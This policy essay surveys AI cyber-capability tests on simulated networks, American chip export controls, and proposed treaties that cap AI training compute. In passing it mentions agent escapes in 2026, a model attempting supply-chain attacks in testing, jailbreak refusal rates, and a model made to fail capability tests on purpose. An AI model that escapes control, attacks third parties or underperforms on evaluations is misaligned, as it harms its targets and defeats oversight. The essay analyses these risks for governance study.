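The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, runs these tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April it had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer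 version of the model solved Cooling Tower in May.

| Date (2026) | Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
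| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The December results come from Zero Energy, a harder test given to three OpenAI models. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network, unlike the April one, had no deliberately planted way in. The models were told to gain administrative control of the research systems and had to work out how. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts and notes that an unrelated technical problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

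Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this one network. If the model's true success rate there were below about 78 percent, such a streak would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Repetition cannot correct for conditions that every run shared, however, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several that favored the attacker:

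- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- An error in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

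The setup error does not explain the result by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But nobody knows how the newer models would have done without the error, or against a security team trying to remove them. The test may also have understated the models' abilities, since AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve performance.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

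Attackers outside the laboratory do not need the best models. In late November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with AI services bought through illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

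### What there is left to list

OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models for programming, research and office work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at attacking increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A system control therefore has little to apply to, since the wording that the Wassenaar members chose in 2013 covers software "specially designed" for intrusion, and a general model is not.

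Governments could list the separate software that directs a model through an attack as a controlled tool. The NCSC calls such programs "agentic offensive frameworks" and says their developers originally meant them for red teaming, in which defenders stage attacks on their own organization. Listing them would repeat the mistake of 2013 by restricting defensive work. It would also achieve less than listing spyware did, because a capable model can write many of its own tools, as the models did in the December test.

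A capability control would apply to the models themselves, limiting their performance or the chips and compute they depend on. Like the limits on encryption, it would restrict a product with mostly civil uses. Removing only the dangerous skill would be difficult, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair or exploit it. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever." The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

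However, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker can tolerate a program that sometimes crashes the machine it is working on, but a hospital's security team cannot. This is a reason to slow the spread of the strongest models until defenders have used them, but a weaker reason to keep them from everyone.

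The capabilities that negotiators would be trying to limit are also growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November had been 8 months. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold between annual Wassenaar meetings.

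States can still limit what they attack. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that countries should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. This rule applies whether a person or an AI model carries out the attack. But it is voluntary, and victims often struggle to prove who was responsible.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

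Some AI companies now take a middle course by testing new models for dangerous capabilities and, if they find any, delaying release, adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. Although the tests measure capabilities, the resulting restrictions can depend on the user and purpose, as they do under the American export rule of 2021.

OpenAI applies this approach through its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", and OpenAI released it anyway, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply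 Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

OpenAI relied on safeguards instead of withholding Astra. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰), but they are not, because OpenAI monitors users across conversations and applies tighter limits to accounts it considers risky. The safeguards therefore depend on catching persistent users as much as on refusing individual requests. Anthropic was more restrictive in April, when it held Mythos Preview back from general release.

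OpenAI's threshold compares the model with whatever counts as well protected at the time, so it has no number that will go out of date. The Paris Air Agreement of 1926 similarly compared German airplanes with modern fighters. Both standards have the drawback that the restricted party applies them, since Germany issued its own licenses and OpenAI judges its own models. AISI and Irregular provide outside evidence, but neither can stop a release.

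The arrangement is partly required by law. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But California lets developers set the thresholds, and the European law exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

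Testing has technical limits too. A model that fails a test may succeed with better tools, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Tests can also be dangerous, as the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 showed. Restrictions on access work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, users can remove the safeguards.

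Limits on access are better suited to stopping criminals than to restraining armies. AISI was able to test the Astra models with their safeguards off because OpenAI allowed it, and a company could give its country's military the same access. If rival states wanted to use test results as a trigger for shared restrictions, each would have to show the other how well its best models attack networks. A government could cheat by submitting a weaker model or instructing a strong one to fail. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would apply to the test, because a rival would learn from an honest result which of its own defenses no longer work.

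## AI chips: one side denies the other an input

A government needs a rival's cooperation to test the rival's AI models, but not to withhold the chips used to train them. Since October 2022, the United States has used export licenses to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. This is an input control, like the limits on enriched uranium, but it is not based on a treaty. China never agreed to it, and the United States accepts no matching limit on itself.

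### The supply chain

AI chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and developers train leading models on many thousands of them working together. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make such chips, which contain billions of transistors and need scarce high-bandwidth memory.

Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their best chips. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A country cut off from these companies would need years to replace them.

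American law applies to TSMC's factories through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. ASML also needs Dutch licenses to export its machines, and the Dutch government has kept the extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, three years before the American chip rules began.

### Thresholds, and chips designed to fit under them

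The rules need a number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary one. The main measure is

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, so its TPP is the same at either bit length.

The October 2022 rule controlled chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition targeted large clusters, where chips constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia responded by making the H800, which it could sell legally in China because it kept the H100's computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

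The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and built the reasoning model R1 from it. After R1 came out in January 2025, Nvidia lost roughly $589 billion in market value in one day. Dodge and Hochberg repeat the report that R1 cost under $6 million to train, but that figure comes from V3's final training run and leaves out earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

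In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the condition on data exchange, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. To stop companies from combining many small, powerful chips, it also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 was not controlled if its density was below 3.2.

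Nvidia then designed the H20. It has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 and a die area of about 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 2.9. German aircraft makers had similarly designed planes around the Allied limits of 1922.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Data exchange (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled since October 2022 |
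| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, allowed again that July |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of refusal |

The H20 has faster memory than the H100. This helps more with running a finished model than with training one, because a running model spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The 2023 thresholds did not limit memory speed, so they were poorly suited to restricting chips for that use.

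### The diffusion rule and the return of legal sales

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced caps on purchases, and China would have remained barred. According to JD Supra, the rule also covered some closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the trained weights.

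Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the protests from industry and allies that came before the announcement. The administration also reversed its policy on China. It stopped sales of the H20 chip there in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

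In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau now considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, one of the rule's examples, has a TPP of about 20,900.

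The seller must certify that exports to China will not delay American orders, and that it will ship no more than half as many units of the product to China as it has shipped to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The H200's total processing performance is more than three times the 2023 threshold, so the government has stopped trying to hold China below a fixed level of performance. The new conditions are meant instead to keep China behind the United States.

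### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. This was legal. The bureau had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

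The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, and operators have to add together data centers that work as a single unit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. At the same efficiency, a cluster just under the limit could have trained it in about five months instead of two. The rule would therefore slow a company of DeepSeek's size but probably not stop it. It is a much tighter constraint on a company that needs tens of thousands of chips.

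By December 2026 the main rules were as follows.

| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| Chips above the January 2026 limits, sold to China | License needed, presumption of refusal |
| H200 and weaker controlled chips, sold to China | License needed, decided case by case |
| Controlled chips sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | License needed, presumption of refusal |
| Chips for a data center abroad that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | License needed, decided case by case |
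| Controlled chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License needed, unless the buyer or its parent company is American |

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's. American sanctions cut off Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, from TSMC in 2020, but large numbers of processors that TSMC made for another Chinese customer ended up in chips Huawei sold.

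### How many chips get through

On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the rules.

Smugglers usually lie about the buyer or the goods. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where their machines were going. In December 2025 American prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, in part by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

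Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. CNAS researchers put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That would be roughly a million chips if each takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The two estimates cover different periods, and both rely heavily on inference because smuggling leaves few records.

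Better tracking might help enforcement. According to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), Nvidia will require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. But enforcement also depends on the government's commitment. The November announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

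### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories make advanced chips with older equipment that must print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the American export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the figure is now a year and a half old. It is still much smaller than the million or so Nvidia chips implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

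China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that China's best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. They remain some months behind. The estimate compares only released models, and American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

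One reason the gap is not wider is that developers can learn from a finished model's outputs without owning the chips that trained it, and chip controls do not prevent this. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, in violation of their owners' terms.

### What the controls caused

Some effects are easy to trace. Nvidia would not have designed the H800 or the H20 without the thresholds, and buyers would not pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy legally. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. Liang had some reason to exaggerate, but the company's efforts to use less computing power are consistent with a real shortage.

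It is much harder to say how far the controls have held back Chinese models. American companies were already ahead in October 2022 and have since spent far more on data centers. The controls were also slow to take effect, because the H800 was legal for a year and Chinese companies stockpiled chips. Some of the seven-month gap would therefore exist without the controls, but nobody has a good way to measure how much. DeepSeek's efficiency is equally weak evidence that the controls backfired, because developers everywhere have been learning to do more with less computing.

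China's drive to make its own chips also began earlier. The government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano 2026), a commentary for investors, argues that Washington has given Huawei and its rival Cambricon an opening that subsidies never could. The controls probably did help the two chipmakers, by leaving other Chinese companies with fewer alternatives to domestic chips.

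But in 2026 Beijing protected those chipmakers even when Washington permitted sales. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. China's current shortage is therefore partly its own choice, although Beijing might have chosen differently if Washington had never shown it could cut off the supply.

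### A limit that China never accepted

Because the United States acted alone, it avoided the trade-off between verification and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Neither country has to let inspectors into its data centers. But China has nothing to gain by complying. It breaks no promise when its companies evade the controls, and it has no reason to help catch smugglers.

China can also retaliate. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, missiles and much else. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the return of H20 sales that July to an agreement on rare earths. Each country bargained with access to an input that the other could not easily replace, but neither promised to limit its military AI.

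Much of the burden falls on civil users because the thresholds are based on what a chip can do, regardless of who owns it. A Chinese hospital that wants the best chips to train a model on medical scans faces the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory. The November rule makes an exception for the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This adds a narrow test of purpose to a control based on capability, and it is an odd one because it favors advertising over medical research.

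The controls also burden countries that are not the target. A university in Brazil now needs a license to import advanced chips, while an American-owned data center nearby does not. Cloud companies must investigate who ultimately owns their customers. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### Denial or delay

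Dodge and Hochberg think these costs are worth paying and want stricter controls. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. The same model, they write, can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. The denial they propose instead would extend to cloud access and software, to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and to chips that have already escaped. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that contains this argument, from their conversation with it and with their editing.)

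A model's uses are hard to inspect, as they say, but computing power is more amenable to inspections and ceilings than they claim. The January rule caps shipments and has laboratories test chips, and the November rule adds up a data center's computing power. Denying China chips depends on counting them as much as a treaty would. The advantage of denial is that an exporter can count chips at the factory without China's permission, but this advantage shrinks once the chips are abroad.

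Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty, which they cite as evidence that agreements with determined rivals fail, also suggest that denial can fail. The victors imposed the treaty on Germany, so its limits on aircraft were closer to denial than to an agreement between equals. German manufacturers got around those limits by opening factories abroad, and Chinese AI companies have rented data centers abroad to get around limits on chips.

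Horowitz and Kahn expect export controls only to buy time, because scarcity rewards whoever finds a substitute. The country imposing the controls could use that time to invest in extending its lead or to win more of the world market.

The two pairs would therefore judge the same results differently. Dodge and Hochberg want a lasting lead, large enough for "technical overmatch". By that standard the controls are falling short, since restricted chips reach China in quantity, Washington has licensed the H200, and Chinese models are only months behind. Dodge and Hochberg criticize enforcement at length and would blame it for these results. Horowitz and Kahn would expect China to make its own chips eventually, and would consider the controls a success if the United States had done something useful in the meantime. Washington reversed its policy on the H20 within three months, which makes it hard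 to believe it had a plan for that time.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that slightly weaker open models are good enough for most military work. If so, even a long lead in the best models might do little to limit China's armed forces. The chip controls mainly hinder the training of the largest models and hardly affect the cheap navigation modules that guide drones.

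## Agreed limits on AI training: controlling capability by treaty

American chip controls leave American companies free to train models as large as they like. A treaty on training would bind both the United States and China, and each would let the other verify its compliance. Most proposals would control capability through a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a training run must be declared, requires a license, or is prohibited.

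The size of a run depends on three quantities:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

An Nvidia H100 in a large cluster does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. At that rate, 10,000 of them take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in American rules, and 100,000 take about 29 days.

### What the two countries would show each other

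Daley examines a possible treaty between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size on the chips that the treaty covers, and could carry it out only under monitoring. Neither would have to stop training, but each would have warning of what the other was building. Daley considers this a weaker agreement than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprises less damaging.

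AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would disclose most of the information. National law would require them to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare some of these records with chip inventories and ask to visit a site if the two did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

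| What the secretariat needs to know | Who reveals it | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site has | Cluster operators, chipmakers | How much computing power the country could mobilize |
| How the chips are connected and how busy they are | Cluster operators, cloud companies | Bottlenecks, breakdowns, and which sites do national-security work |
| What the chips are computing | AI laboratories | How a laboratory organizes its training and how often it experiments |

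The secretariat would have to work fast, because a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take months on 10,000 H100s but only four weeks on 100,000. A request for access, a refusal and an appeal could easily take longer than four weeks, and by then someone could have copied the model. Daley therefore wants operators to report while a run is under way, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties that rise in steps, from extra inspections to a loss of market access.

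The treaty would also need help from other countries that host chips, and it depends on neither government expecting a small lead in AI to become permanent. A government that expected this would have no reason to warn its rival, however good the monitoring.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control. First, as Coe and Vaynman argue, giving inspectors access reassures one side but exposes the other. Second, better tools for analyzing data help inspectors catch cheating, but also let them infer more about matters other than compliance. Third, no instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept.

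The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year shows why the last of these is a political question. Suppose seismographs had left 50 unexplained events a year, and five of them were secret nuclear tests. Inspectors would have had a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test if they visited three of the 50 sites at random, and a 55 percent chance if they visited seven. Seven visits would have been better, but seismologists could not have determined what chance of detection was enough.

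Opponents of the ban also had a genuine technical objection, which was that a government could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the digging and what other signs the tester left behind. Opponents made the assumptions most favorable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test and the consequences of getting caught.

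A treaty on training would invite similar arguments. Governments would have to decide what size of secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly and how reliably they must detect it, and when several smaller runs count as one. An opponent could present any imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

The three problems also make one another worse. Imagine that China fears American analysts will combine its computing records with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to work out when its next model is due. It stops supplying hourly records and offers monthly totals instead. A monthly total can hide a two-week training run, so critics in Washington demand visits to the data centers. Visits would reveal more than the hourly records did, which makes China warier. Better AI may let the Americans recover some of the missing detail, but China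 cannot know how much, or what future tools will find in stored data, so it offers even less. Daley concludes that improving a monitor's technical abilities can make agreement harder to reach.

This account of how talks could fail is plausible, though no one has yet held such talks. Past negotiators sometimes avoided this problem by measuring something very narrow. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that let inspectors tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, without opening the missile.

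Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls "filterability". The equipment would pass on only the answer, and the inspected country could confirm that nothing else gets out. Researchers have limited what leaks out in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody knows whether their methods would withstand a hostile state. Joint testing could help. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that governments can revise.

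### How a threshold ages

The number of operations needed for a given result keeps falling as developers find better methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, within which the training method stayed the same, to see how much capability extra compute buys. They attribute any remaining improvement among the leading models to better methods:

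yearly reduction in compute = e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Here Δb is the yearly gain in capability at a fixed amount of compute, and k is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7). If the sixfold rate continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take far fewer in two years.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same result | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
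| Time on 10,000 H100s | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| H100s needed to finish in 100 days | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |

Two years from now, a developer who stayed just under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations today. To hold capability steady, negotiators would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every 15 months. Each cut would make inspection harder, because inspectors would have less time to catch a run on a smaller cluster.

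The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because estimates of how much compute helps differ between the Llama families. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold. If the rate is threefold, then two years from now the run in the table would still take about a month on 10,000 H100s.

The improvements may also be smaller for small projects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 2,700-fold of that gain, and the rest provide only about a 2.6-fold gain at any size. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves a tenth of the effort in a tiny run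 and three quarters in a huge one. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this scale dependence. If it is real, a secret project on a few hundred chips would benefit less than the table implies.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ is already too high to cover much of the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes training after the initial stage, and calls it bad news for treaties that rely on counting compute. A reply points out that the strongest Claude models may still have used more. The same commenter had guessed that one group of Claude models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, and now thinks half that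 is closer. Outsiders evidently cannot tell from a finished model how much compute its training used, so a treaty would need the developers' records.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic had backed a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point for California's AI law but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. At a rate of sixfold a year, the lower threshold would gain about 15 months.

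Even a well-chosen training threshold doesn't count the compute used to run a model after training. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, or by having it try thousands of answers and keeping the best. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that limiting large training runs is "an imprecise approach" and that later agreements may have to cover use as well. Monitors would then have to watch the everyday business of data centers that serve millions of customers.

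A cap would still slow progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve sixfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a thirtyfold annual increase in compute. A fixed cap would stop the growth in compute but not the improvement in methods, although developers also need compute for the experiments that produce better methods.

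### Treaties that would halt frontier training

Other proposals go further than a warning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fear that AI smarter than people at everything would lead to human extinction. They would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, perhaps for decades. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the ban, first with sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting the forbidden project in other ways.

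*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with three others from 2025, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | License or monitoring above | Ban above | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ | More than 16 H100s only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ | None given |
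| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | License above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | License above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which reflects how little anyone knows about how much training is dangerous. A ban at 10²⁷ would not have stopped any of the Claude models that used less than 10²⁶.

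Scher and colleagues set their hardware limit so low to leave a large margin. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise monitors would have to watch ever smaller clusters until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They cite the transformer, which by itself cut the compute required about sevenfold. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That argument weakens as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects this shift to speed up progress.

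The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite approach to research in its "Plan A", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as an ambitious plan for an international effort. backslashN and a reply explain that Plan A would require developers to publish their better methods, on the reasoning that monitors would already be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If less compute is enough, hidden projects become easier and the pause cannot last as long. Publishing methods better protects scientific freedom, but it makes the treaty depend even more on finding every large cluster.

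#### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding secret clusters. Monitors can track new chips because few companies make them, and can shut down a known site by cutting its power. Satellites can also reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling towers. But smaller clusters are easier to hide, because one with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

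The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a determined government could also hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders cannot trace the owners of about a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips. According to the table above, 4,800 H100s could do in 100 days next year what takes 29,000 now. A cluster of that size would be too small for satellites to find reliably and would need less than half a percent of the untraced chips.

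#### Measuring something other than compute

A limit could instead be set on how well a model predicts text, which researchers measure as its "loss". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. Loss reflects improvements in method as well as size, so such a limit would go out of date more slowly than one based on the number of operations. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than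 it was.

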